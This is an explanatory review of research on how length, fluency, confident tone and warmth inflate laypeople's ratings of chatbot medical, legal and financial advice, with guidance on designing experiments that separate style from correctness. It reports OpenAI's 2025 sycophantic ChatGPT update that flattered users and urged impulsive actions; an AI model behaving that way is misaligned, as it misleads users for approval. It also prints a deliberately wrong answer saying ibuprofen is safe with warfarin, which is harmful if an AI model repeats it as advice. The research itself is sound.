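# How length, fluency, confident tone and warmth raise lay ratings of chatbot advice

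## What a lay rating of advice measures

A lay rating of chatbot advice is a score, or a choice between two answers, from someone without professional training in the field. Researchers collect these ratings to compare chatbots with doctors, lawyers and financial planners, and AI companies use them to train their models. The rating depends partly on whether the advice is right, and partly on how long the answer is, how easily it reads, and how confident and warm it sounds.

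A person on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The chatbot could answer, "Not without asking your doctor or pharmacist. Ibuprofen and warfarin together can cause serious bleeding." It could also answer, wrongly, "I'm so sorry your back is giving you trouble, and well done for checking first. Ibuprofen is absolutely fine here. Warfarin works on the blood and ibuprofen works on the muscle, so the two never get in each other's way. Take a tablet with food every six hours, rest when you need to, keep gently moving, and you should feel more like yourself by the weekend."

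The short answer is right, and following the long one could put the person in hospital, so a pharmacist would score the short one higher. It is much less clear which one a layperson would score higher, because someone who has never heard of the interaction has little to go on except the wording.

### Raters and their questions

Many lay raters in published research are paid members of online panels. For *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) paid 285 US adults $3 each to judge financial advice to fictional people in a 15-minute survey. They recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies study participants, and accepted only people with at least 100 earlier submissions and a 95% approval rate, so the raters were practised at surveys. The raters also averaged 2.66 correct answers on a standard three-question test of financial literacy, and three-quarters used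 AI regularly or frequently, so they probably do not represent all bank customers. Some studies use far fewer raters, such as *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), in which ten laypeople with an average age of about 25 scored chatbot answers to medical questions that strangers had posted online.

Patients and ordinary users, by contrast, rate advice on their own problems. Pollsters ask them for a general verdict, and a chatbot's maker may collect clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These clicks do not record whether the user liked the facts, the tone or the speed, and they come only from users who choose to click.

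Studies differ in what they ask raters as well as in who the raters are. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* had laypeople score how actionable, understandable and trustworthy each answer was. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) had participants rate trustworthiness and completeness. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) asked participants how willing they would be to act on legal advice. Other researchers ask about empathy or overall quality. Of these measures, willingness to act is the closest to reliance, which means following the advice in a decision, but it is only a stated intention.

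Scores on these questions tend to rise and fall together. Among the ten items that Kapadia and colleagues used, overall quality was the strongest predictor of trust, and trust was the strongest predictor of intended reliance, both with standardised coefficients of about 0.6. Each person answered all ten items in one sitting, so some of that agreement may come from a general liking for the answer that affected every score.

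Raters can also score a style higher on one item and lower on another, so a survey with only one of those items would give a partial result. The researchers wrote each recommendation in three styles: neutral AI assistant, certified planner and online forum. Raters scored the chatty forum style about 0.22 standard deviations above the AI style on a combined scale of readability, clear reasoning and fit to the situation, but they rated its source 0.17 standard deviations less knowledgeable.

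The public, too, seems to judge helpfulness and accuracy separately. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of US adults, found that 47% of those who used chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful. In an earlier Pew survey, summarised by Healthcare Dive, only 18% rated it extremely or very accurate, though more than 40% found it easy to understand. The surveys used different samples, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a high helpfulness rating is not evidence that the rater judged the information accurate.

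### Why correctness needs its own reference

Asking lay raters whether an answer is accurate measures only their impression of its accuracy. Measuring correctness requires a reference that the raters do not see, such as an answer key, a panel of experts or the law in force. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians score the same chatbot answers for medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. Such a panel is imperfect, and agreement among these five was only moderate. Answer keys are more definite but suit exam questions better than the messy questions people actually ask, and the correct answer to a legal question can vary by country.

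Waiting for the outcome is of limited help in judging advice. Kapadia and colleagues sorted their financial scenarios partly by external uncertainty (how much the outcome depends on unpredictable events) and verifiability (whether the recommendation can be checked against an established principle). Advice to diversify is sound for someone with all their savings in one company's shares, but it will look foolish if the shares then double. The person on warfarin may take ibuprofen for a week without a bleed, feel better, and give the advice a thumbs-up. A legal dispute that settles produces no ruling on whether the advice behind it was correct.

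Raters expressed more concern about safety when the stakes of a financial decision were high (by 0.44 standard deviations) and less when a clear principle applied (by 0.29). But the researchers had checked the recommendation in every scenario and kept it the same across styles, so the experiment cannot show whether raters would have noticed a bad recommendation.

### Four cues

A cue is a feature of how an answer is written that a rater can notice without knowing whether the answer is right. The wrong answer about ibuprofen has all four cues that researchers have studied most closely in this setting.

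"Rest when you need to, keep gently moving" adds length, which makes the reply look thorough, but it has no bearing on the question. Fluency is wording and layout that a reader takes in without effort, as in "the two never get in each other's way". Psychologists call the felt ease of reading and understanding a text processing fluency, and readers can mistake that ease for a sign of truth. "Absolutely fine" makes the tone confident. People often take an adviser's expressed certainty as a sign of knowledge, a tendency called the confidence heuristic. Warmth is wording that signals friendliness, care and good intent, such as "I'm so sorry your back is giving you trouble".

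A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, that is, without agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, it might say "I know it hurts, but please don't take ibuprofen" to a user who hoped to hear that they could.

Relying on a cue such as length can be sensible. It depends on cue validity, which is how strongly the cue correlates with correctness in the answers people actually see. A rater who prefers longer answers is making a reasonable guess if those answers are usually better informed. But when a model writes every answer at length and with confidence, neither cue helps the rater judge which answers are correct.

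### Inflation and discrimination

Rating inflation is the rise in a rating that a cue causes when correctness stays the same. Discrimination is how well ratings separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and the gap between the average scores of the two is its simplest measure. A cue can produce plenty of inflation and leave discrimination untouched. Some invented scores on a seven-point scale make the difference visible:

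| Style of the answers | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Warm, with an equal lift for both | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Warm, with a lift for the wrong answer only | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Warmth raises ratings by an average of one point in both warm cases. If it raises all ratings equally, the chatbot has an unfair advantage over a terse professional, but its correct answers still outscore its wrong ones. If only wrong answers get the lift, the ratings no longer indicate which answers are correct. An equal lift also distorts comparisons when some answers are warmer than others. If warmth were worth two and a half points, a warm wrong answer would score 5.5 and beat a plain correct one at 5, which is the danger in the ibuprofen example.

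The financial experiment measured how much style can inflate ratings. With the recommendation unchanged, the planner's style scored a third of a standard deviation above the AI style for readability, reasoning and fit, and it lowered concern about safety by a quarter. Style may not have been the only difference, because independent readers found possibly material extra information in five of the eight sets of answers, though mostly in the forum versions.

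A conversational manner can also inflate lay ratings of false advice. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people asked a health chatbot a question and received incorrect information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was highly conversational. Because every participant received misinformation, the experiment doesn't show whether a conversational manner would raise the credibility of correct answers as much.

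The small medical study offers some evidence that laypeople are poor at telling better answers from worse ones. Physicians' scores differed clearly across three leading models of 2025, with ChatGPT rated highest on accuracy and lowest on potential harm. Laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete, but trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate. With only ten raters and 30 questions, this evidence is weak. The two groups also answered different questions, and the physicians flagged very few invented facts, so there may not have been many serious errors for laypeople to miss.

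### From rating to training

Inflated ratings are a problem for researchers, and they also affect what chatbots write through preference training. A person usually compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which scores new answers by how likely people are to prefer them. The chatbot then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Any cue that reliably wins comparisons can therefore earn reward, whether or not the raters knew they were responding to it.

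OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how relying on users' ratings can go wrong. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, some for correctness and safety and others for whether users like the answer. For an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI followed the response of a small group of users who had tried the model and seemed to like it.

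The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The episode therefore cannot be blamed on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, but favourable lay ratings did help a worse model reach release.

### How many people ask

Chatbot advice is now common. In June 2026, 51% of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they use AI chatbots. In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one.

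Health is the best-documented use. Using the same June survey of 3,488 adults, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) put the share who had used them for health information in the past year at 32%, a similar figure that suggests the estimate is sound.

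Estimates of how many people use AI for their finances vary widely. Kapadia and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% of consumers had used AI for financial advice or information. The figure comes from JD Power's *As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices*, which is based on 4,000 responses from July 2025 and covers the previous three months. In March 2026, Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* found that 25% of respondents had ever used AI for their finances and 9% had made a saving, budgeting or spending decision based on it.

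The polling company Gallup got a still lower figure. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports that 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had turned to AI tools. About three-quarters of adults had sought any guidance, so the figure is equivalent to roughly one adult in seven. Morga (2026), in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, gives the sample as 5,075 adults in March and April 2026, but the headline omits that the figure covers only adults who had sought guidance. Only 3% of adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise.

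For law, the main evidence is British. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a survey run by the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, between December 2025 and January 2026. Of 3,287 people, 1,428 had been in a legal dispute in the past two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. The true national share may be lower, because the participants were recruited through Prolific and so were all comfortable online. Only 6% of chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone, and on average they used 3.7 sources of help. But chatbot users were less likely than other people with disputes to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% compared with 44.6%).

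Seventy-seven of the 233 shared their conversations. Many wanted the law explained or a letter drafted, and many also wanted comfort. One person, quoted in JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), asked what happens in court and added, "I'm scared about the process". A kind reply is part of the help for someone in that position, who may sincerely rate it highly whether or not it gets the law right. JUSTICE has yet to examine how good the chatbots' replies were, or whether people acted on them.

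## Comparing chatbot answers with those of professionals

Much of the concern about lay ratings began with studies in which people compared chatbot answers with those of doctors or lawyers and mostly preferred the chatbot's. In the best known, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions that verified physicians had answered on a Reddit medical forum and put them to ChatGPT. Evaluators read the two answers to each question in random order, without knowing which was the chatbot's. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 comparisons, and rated 78.5% of its answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'.

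UC San Diego announced the study in a press release titled *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*. Five clinicians, rather than patients, evaluated the answers, with three assigned to each question. All five had co-written the paper. They did not score accuracy separately and considered it only as part of overall quality. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words, compared with 52 for the physicians' answers.

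ChatGPT's longer answers sometimes included more advice. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician replied that it sounded fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT sympathised, explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes, listed symptoms that would need urgent care and called blindness unlikely. All three evaluators chose ChatGPT's answer. They may have liked its kindness or its length, but it also gave useful rinsing instructions that the physician's answer lacked.

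In another case, someone had run into a metal bar and had a headache and a sore neck. The evaluators rated the physician's answer higher on average for quality of information (4.67 out of 5, against 4.33), but all three preferred ChatGPT's answer, which they rated much higher for empathy (4.67 against 2.33). So even clinicians sometimes prefer an answer that they rate slightly lower for quality of information.

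Ayers and colleagues looked separately at the physicians' longer replies. Evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer in about 79% of all comparisons, but in only 62.0% of those involving the longest quarter of physicians' replies. This suggests that length, or something that comes with length, accounts for a good part of the preference. It could account for more, because the longest quarter of physicians' replies included some as short as 62 words, while three-quarters of the chatbot's answers had at least 168. But physicians who wrote more may also have given better advice, in which case length itself would account for less. The researchers warned that evaluators could have mistaken length for empathy.

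That comparison is dated because it used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. Laypeople reached a similar conclusion in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, and later models have also done well against forum replies. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* tested two models from 2025. More than 90% of ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were favourable in nine of ten categories, while at least 45% of ratings of physicians' Reddit replies were unfavourable in nine of the ten.

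A volunteer's reply to a stranger is a weak benchmark, though. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger one, answers from a German hospital's drug information centre, where a senior physician approves every reply. Like Ayers and colleagues, they tested GPT-3.5, and they used the same quality scale. This time all three medical evaluators preferred the physicians' answers and found more factual errors in the chatbot's, even though the chatbot's were more than twice as long (186 words against 77). The questions were harder, because they came from hospital staff and mostly concerned particular patients. The evaluators also recognised the chatbot's text almost every time, so some may have marked it down for being AI. Still, the same model can look better or worse than doctors depending on which doctors it is compared with and how much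 care they have taken.

### Lay ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, by Shruthi Shekar and colleagues, addresses correctness more directly, because physicians graded the AI answers for accuracy before laypeople saw them. The researchers had GPT-3, an even older model, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients. Four physicians then judged whether each answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). Based on their combined scores, 56% of the answers were classed as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

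The study's 300 lay participants formed three separate groups of about 100, and each person judged ten answers. One group tried to say whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and did no better than guessing. Another rated the answers without any information about the source, on scales from 1 to 5 except for a yes-or-no question on validity:

| Lay rating | Doctors' answers | AI answers, high accuracy | AI answers, low accuracy |
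|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the accurate AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' for validity, trustworthiness and completeness, and rated the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'. They were about equally inclined to follow all three kinds of answer. They distinguished poorly between accurate and inaccurate AI answers, rating the accurate ones only 0.20 points higher for trust and 0.15 higher for willingness to follow the advice.

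The paper later appeared in *NEJM AI*. MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* reproduces its abstract, which reports a "high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice". This claim is stronger than the data support, because three verdicts of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy group. The group could therefore include answers that no physician had called wrong.

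The physicians may also have graded too harshly because they knew that an AI had written the answers. In a further test, physicians who knew the source scored AI answers below doctors' answers for accuracy, while those who did not know it scored the two about equally. The three sets of answers also responded to different questions, which could have widened or narrowed the gap between accurate and inaccurate answers.

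Length probably doesn't explain the doctors' low scores here, since all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. Their scores on a standard readability formula didn't differ significantly either. Yet participants rated the AI answers easier to understand, at about 4.5 against 4.0 for the doctors'. Readability formulas measure word and sentence length, so they miss careless writing. One doctor's answer, on how a footballer should tape his fingers, has several misspellings and a sentence that is hard to follow. Laypeople may have marked down answers like that one for their wording, but they may equally have found the advice less useful.

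The remaining participants read that a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI help had written the answers. The label "doctor" made people trust the accurate AI answers more, but did not significantly change their trust in the inaccurate ones. The stated author can therefore affect ratings of the same text, so a study has to hide the source or vary it deliberately to separate its effect from that of style.

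### A review of ten health studies

Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies from 2023 to early 2025. When they pooled the four with comparable data on empathy, AI answers scored about one standard deviation above physicians' answers, a large difference. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.44 to 1.60, and the researchers attributed roughly three-quarters of the variation between results to real differences between the studies rather than chance.

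Results vary between studies. Among 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis, ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher than neurologists on an empathy scale from 10 to 50, but no higher for satisfaction. In a study of bowel disease, ChatGPT and specialists scored almost the same for empathy (3.98 and 3.95 out of 5). In a Chinese study of questions about autism, evaluators preferred physicians' answers 46.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 34.9%. Laypeople in an American study were clearly more satisfied with AI replies to patients' messages than with professionals' replies (3.96 against 3.05).

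The review found no randomised trials. Some of its studies used patients as raters and others used clinicians. The models were mostly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results describe an earlier generation of chatbots. The pooled figure measures how empathetic an answer seemed, not whether the advice was right.

One of the ten studies collected both lay ratings and medical judgements. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from a German website and asked GPT-4 to answer them as if it were a physician. According to Richter and colleagues, 64 patients rated its answers as more empathetic and more useful than those of the website's medical experts. Physicians also scored GPT-4's answers higher for correctness (4.51 against 3.55 out of 5) and found fewer of them potentially harmful.

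But ChatGPT gave a few answers that the physicians considered potentially harmful, and the patients rated these highly too. Lay raters can therefore prefer the more accurate source overall and still miss its dangerous mistakes. Missing them could harm a patient who received one of the bad answers, even if it might not matter to someone using ratings to choose between two chatbots.

### Legal advice

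The most informative legal comparison comes from Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, who ran three experiments with 288 UK residents. They wrote 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real ones from an online forum. Three lawyers, each a specialist in one of these fields, answered them, and so did GPT-4o. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine of the lawyers' answers and nine of the chatbot's, and scored how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice, from 1 to 9:

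| Participants | Chatbot's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Both groups combined | 7.32 | 7.02 |
| Source hidden, repeated with 78 new people | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who did not know the source were more willing to act on the chatbot's advice than on the lawyers', and a repeat study confirmed this. The difference was modest, though, and they were quite willing to act on both. People who did know the source showed no significant preference, mainly because they rated the lawyers' advice higher than the other group had. The evidence that showing the source changed the preference is weak, because the data were only about 1.6 times as likely if there was such an effect as if there was none.

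In the last experiment, 110 other people judged whether a lawyer or an AI had written each text. Given one of each, they would rate the lawyer's text as more likely to be a lawyer's work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants who weren't told the source may therefore have formed their own suspicions about it.

The lawyers' answers averaged 170 words and the chatbot's 124, although Schneiders and colleagues describe them as broadly comparable in length. The gap would have been larger if the researchers had not cut the property lawyer's opening summaries of the facts. The chatbot's answers were harder to read, averaging 72 on the Lix index, which rises with longer sentences and longer words, while the lawyers' averaged 57. The researchers suggest that participants may have taken complexity for quality, which would contradict the usual idea that people favour text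 that is easy to read. They also point out that lawyers tend to hedge while chatbots often sound sure of themselves.

Nobody checked whether any of the advice was correct, and in some cases the two answers conflicted. One question came from a homeowner whose council had rejected a planned metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT recommended complying with the council. The planning lawyer replied that, unless the property is listed or in a protected area, a fence needs no permission if it is within the limits of a 2015 planning order, which cover height but not material or colour. If the lawyer is right, a homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice could give up a fence they were entitled to build.

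Some people already act on such advice. *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton thesis, reports that 21% of more than 900 people had used a chatbot for legal advice, and that the vast majority of those had found it credible and acted on it.

### Why these comparisons cannot isolate style

It is tempting to look for one feature that explains why people so often prefer the chatbot. Length is the obvious candidate, but the preferences do not follow it:

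| Comparison | Raters | Words per answer: chatbot / professionals | Preferred or rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | Clinicians | 211 / 52 | Chatbot |
| Krichevsky and colleagues | Physicians | 186 / 77 | Professionals |
| Shekar and colleagues | Laypeople | 40–44 / 47 | Chatbot, when accurate |
| Schneiders and colleagues, source hidden | Laypeople | 124 / 170 | Chatbot |

Length may still have had an effect. Replacing a professional's answer with a chatbot's changes the length, tone, completeness, advice and author all at once, and these changes can have opposing effects. Perhaps people liked the lawyers' answers more for their length but less for their hedging. In one example, a tenant asked about a landlord who had agreed to a dog and then threatened eviction because of a "no pets" clause. The lawyer explained at length that the lease might have been changed orally,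 but warned, "This is a hard argument to make". ChatGPT gave a shorter answer and dealt with the uncertainty mostly by recommending evidence and further advice. If people preferred it, the reason could be its brevity, its tone, or its suggestion to contact a housing charity.

Some researchers have tried to remove the effect of length. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked ChatGPT for answers about as long as the health professionals' own. Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, controlled for length when oncologists compared answers. Neither method removes the other differences between the answers, including any in the advice itself.

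Chatbot answers may deserve their higher ratings. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, for example, they scored higher than the experts' answers for accuracy and completeness. If laypeople prefer such answers, their preference is partly good judgement and should not all be counted as rating inflation.

Only three lawyers, each with their own style, wrote the human answers in the study by Schneiders and colleagues, so the results don't show how people react to lawyers in general. A thousand more participants would have given a more precise estimate of how people react to the same 36 texts, but would not have solved this problem.

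Comparisons of whole answers are still useful for some decisions. A clinic can use one to learn whether patients would like AI-drafted replies better than the ones it now sends, as long as the human answers are typical of its own staff's and someone other than the patients checks the advice. The clinic does not need to know which cue patients are responding to, but a company that trains a chatbot on ratings does, because training could reinforce that cue without improving accuracy.

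### When people prefer the wrong treatment

Besides style, a preference for a particular kind of advice may also pull lay ratings away from correctness. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, studied this in India, where doctors often prescribe antibiotics and injections that clinical guidelines advise against. They showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both bots in a pair asked similar questions and made the same correct diagnosis. One then recommended what the guidelines advise, such as rest, fluids and paracetamol if the fever rose. The other recommended what local patients are used to, such as five days of antibiotics for the cold.

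When asked whose advice they would accept, 54% of participants chose the over-prescribing bot in at least two of the three cases. This result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, although the abstract describes it as a majority rejecting guideline-based advice. Preferences differed much more clearly by education, with 72% of people who had no schooling beyond grade 12 preferring the over-prescribing bot, compared with 36% of those with a degree.

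Many participants thought a consultation should end in treatment. One found the guideline-based bot too passive and said, "Action is better than doing nothing." Another asked why anyone would take time off work to see a doctor and then be sent home to rest. Only two of the 100 said that one reason for their choice was that antibiotics do not work on viruses.

Some participants also called the over-prescribing bot smarter, more human or more empathetic, although the researchers had kept the conversations nearly identical apart from the treatment and had swapped the small remaining differences between the bots. These participants seem to have liked the prescription and then credited the bot with a better manner. In any study that asks people to rate both an answer's empathy and its quality, a high empathy score may likewise come from liking the advice, so a correlation between the two scores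 does not show that warm wording raised the quality rating.

The researchers then added a short explanation to the guideline-based advice, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not the common cold, and tested it with 100 new participants. This time 85% preferred the guideline-based bot, and it gained support in both education groups. Several participants said the explanation helped them judge or check the advice. It also made the answer longer, and one participant took the mere presence of a reason as a sign that the bot was educated. The experiment did not include an equally long explanation with a bad reason, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the relevant fact and how much from the appearance of a reason.

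## Designing a test that separates style from correctness

To find out how much of a rating comes from style, researchers have to vary the style of an answer independently of its correctness. The standard method is a factorial design, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another. With one cue and two levels of each factor, every question gets four answers. These invented ones respond to the question about warfarin and ibuprofen, with warmth as the cue:

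| | Plain | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | You asked about back pain. Ibuprofen is not safe with warfarin unless your doctor agrees. Together they can cause serious bleeding. | I'm sorry your back hurts. Ibuprofen is not safe with warfarin unless your doctor agrees. Together they can cause serious bleeding. |
| Wrong | You asked about back pain. Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, so you needn't ask your doctor. Together they don't cause bleeding. | I'm sorry your back hurts. Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, so you needn't ask your doctor. Together they don't cause bleeding. |

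All four answers are 21 words long, and the plain and warm versions differ only in the opening sentence. If raters consistently score the warm wrong answer above the plain wrong one, the warm opening has inflated the rating.

### Building the answers

The test needs questions that experts can settle before any rater sees the answers, which rules out matters of opinion. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested warmth on 407 people who had to approve or reject a flood-defence budget for a fictional city. The fictional setting kept people's existing opinions out of the experiment, but neither the experts in the story nor the chatbot that argued against them had a right answer. More than half of those who first approved the budget changed their minds after talking to the chatbot, and nobody can tell whether their decisions got better or worse.

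The wrong answers in such a test can be real mistakes or invented ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used three models' own answers to exam and trivia questions, and between 50% and 63% of those answers were right. Real mistakes are like those users would see, but they tend to fall on harder questions, so the correct and wrong answers differ in more than correctness. Writing a correct and a wrong version of each answer solves that problem, but the writer may make the mistakes too obvious.

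Whether raters notice a mistake depends a good deal on how obvious it is. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot conversations that differed in accuracy, tone and disclaimers. 11% accepted the wrong advice about heartburn as accurate, but 36% accepted the wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision. A test with glaring mistakes will make raters look discerning, so it is best to use the kinds of mistake that current chatbots make.

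A test needs both correct and wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted the chatbot more did better when its first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. If the first answers had all been right or all been wrong, the researchers would have concluded that trust only helps or only hurts.

They also need to test every combination of the factors. Denecke and Gabarron had ten correct conversations and five wrong ones, with tone and disclaimers spread unevenly among them, so they could not isolate the effect of tone. They also did not randomise the order, and they describe their results as exploratory. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied displayed confidence and sources in *When Should I Trust This?*, and systematically varied correctness, topic and type of indicator across 5,151 people.

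Each rater should see only one version of each question, because anyone who read both the correct and the wrong ibuprofen answers would notice the conflict. With four questions and four groups of raters, each group can see one question in each version, and every question still gets rated in all four versions. Steyvers and colleagues balanced nine styles this way, combining three lengths with three degrees of certainty.

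### Checking that nothing else has changed

Once the answers are written, experts grade them without knowing the intended style of each. For the ibuprofen question, a pharmacist could list every claim and recommendation in the plain and warm versions and check whether the lists match. Denecke and Gabarron skipped this step and judged accuracy themselves, with no clinician to check their judgement.

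The check matters most when a model does the rewriting. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) prompted models to sound cautious or authoritative. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers graded a sample and found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and contained fewer claims. Those models are out of date, but a current model can also change an answer's content while changing its tone.

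Making an answer sound more confident always changes its substance somewhat. "Ibuprofen is definitely unsafe with warfarin" is a stronger claim than "ibuprofen may be unsafe with warfarin", and where the evidence is thin, the hedged version is more accurate. The experts therefore have to grade the stated certainty as well as the advice. Length is also hard to isolate, because lengthening an answer without adding information means padding it, and people may react differently to padding than to an answer that is long because it covers more.

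Raters must also notice the difference in style. Denecke and Gabarron found that tone made little difference, but their participants thought the chatbot sounded confident however it phrased its advice, so the two tones may simply have been too alike. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) describes a suitable check, in which people compared two texts making the same claim and marked on a five-point scale which one sounded more confident. It is better to give this task to a separate group, as Hosking and colleagues did, because a question about tone can alert raters to the purpose of the study.

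The same group can rate the other cues, and software can measure some of them. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of whether language models share human illusions about time, compared paired passages on 15 surface measures, including length, word frequency and sentiment, and tested whether the differences explained which passage a model chose. For one set of rewrites, the researchers also required the length ratio between the two passages in a pair to be between 0.8 and 1.25. They left out the 25 of 250 rewrites that failed automatic checks.

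Changing one style cue often changes another. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, answers in simple language also seemed less assertive to people. Yazan and colleagues confirmed that people noticed their warm wording, but it also made the answers easier to read and included praise such as "Great question", so the test combined warmth with mild flattery. On its own, warmth made the chatbot less persuasive, but this effect was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for length and readability. Because readability had changed along with warmth, they could not tell from the adjustment which of the two was responsible. It is much safer to match the answers on length and readability before the test.

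A cue can also change what people believe about things the answer never mentions. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) give the example of a survey that describes a country as a democracy. Respondents then also become more likely to think the country is in Europe, so their opinions of it may have little to do with democracy. Similarly, a rater may assume that a doctor wrote the more formal of two answers.

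Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which ask about beliefs that the change in wording should not affect. A researcher could ask raters who they think wrote the ibuprofen answer and compare the replies for the plain and warm versions. Telling raters such details in advance also helps, but it controls only beliefs about those details and others closely tied to them. Telling every rater that the same chatbot wrote all the answers would remove guesses about authorship. But if a confident tone leads people to think the chatbot knows more, that is the confidence heuristic itself, and a study of tone should measure it rather than prevent it.

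### Collecting ratings and a decision

A single rating is hard to interpret. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, people read one question and one answer, then responded to single items such as "How good was this response?" on a scale from 1 to 5. A 5 could mean that the answer seemed accurate, kind or easy to follow.

Separate items for accuracy, clarity and care are more informative and can reveal preferences that people do not report. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues asked 191 caregivers what mattered most in a chatbot's answer about a sick child. The caregivers put accuracy and credibility first, but when they rated actual answers, perceived usefulness and thoroughness predicted their satisfaction more strongly than perceived accuracy did.

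A rater's general impression of an answer can still affect every item they score. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different question. Raters marked these as less factual as well as less relevant, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the question. Having one group rate accuracy and another rate overall quality reduces the problem.

A study should also record what people decide to do, because they may rate advice highly without following it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites earlier findings that explanations make people rely on AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Yazan and colleagues found that warmth changed people's confidence in the experts but had no detectable effect on their decisions. In the ibuprofen test, raters could say whether they would take the tablet, ring a pharmacist or look for another source.

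Short exposure is another weakness, because someone who spends a minute on a stranger's problem can't ask a follow-up question or grow tired of the chatbot's manner. First impressions also may not last. The confidence and source indicators that Warren and colleagues tested affected people's initial views, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Researchers can compare each rater's first rating with a second one, collected after the rater has had time to check the advice.

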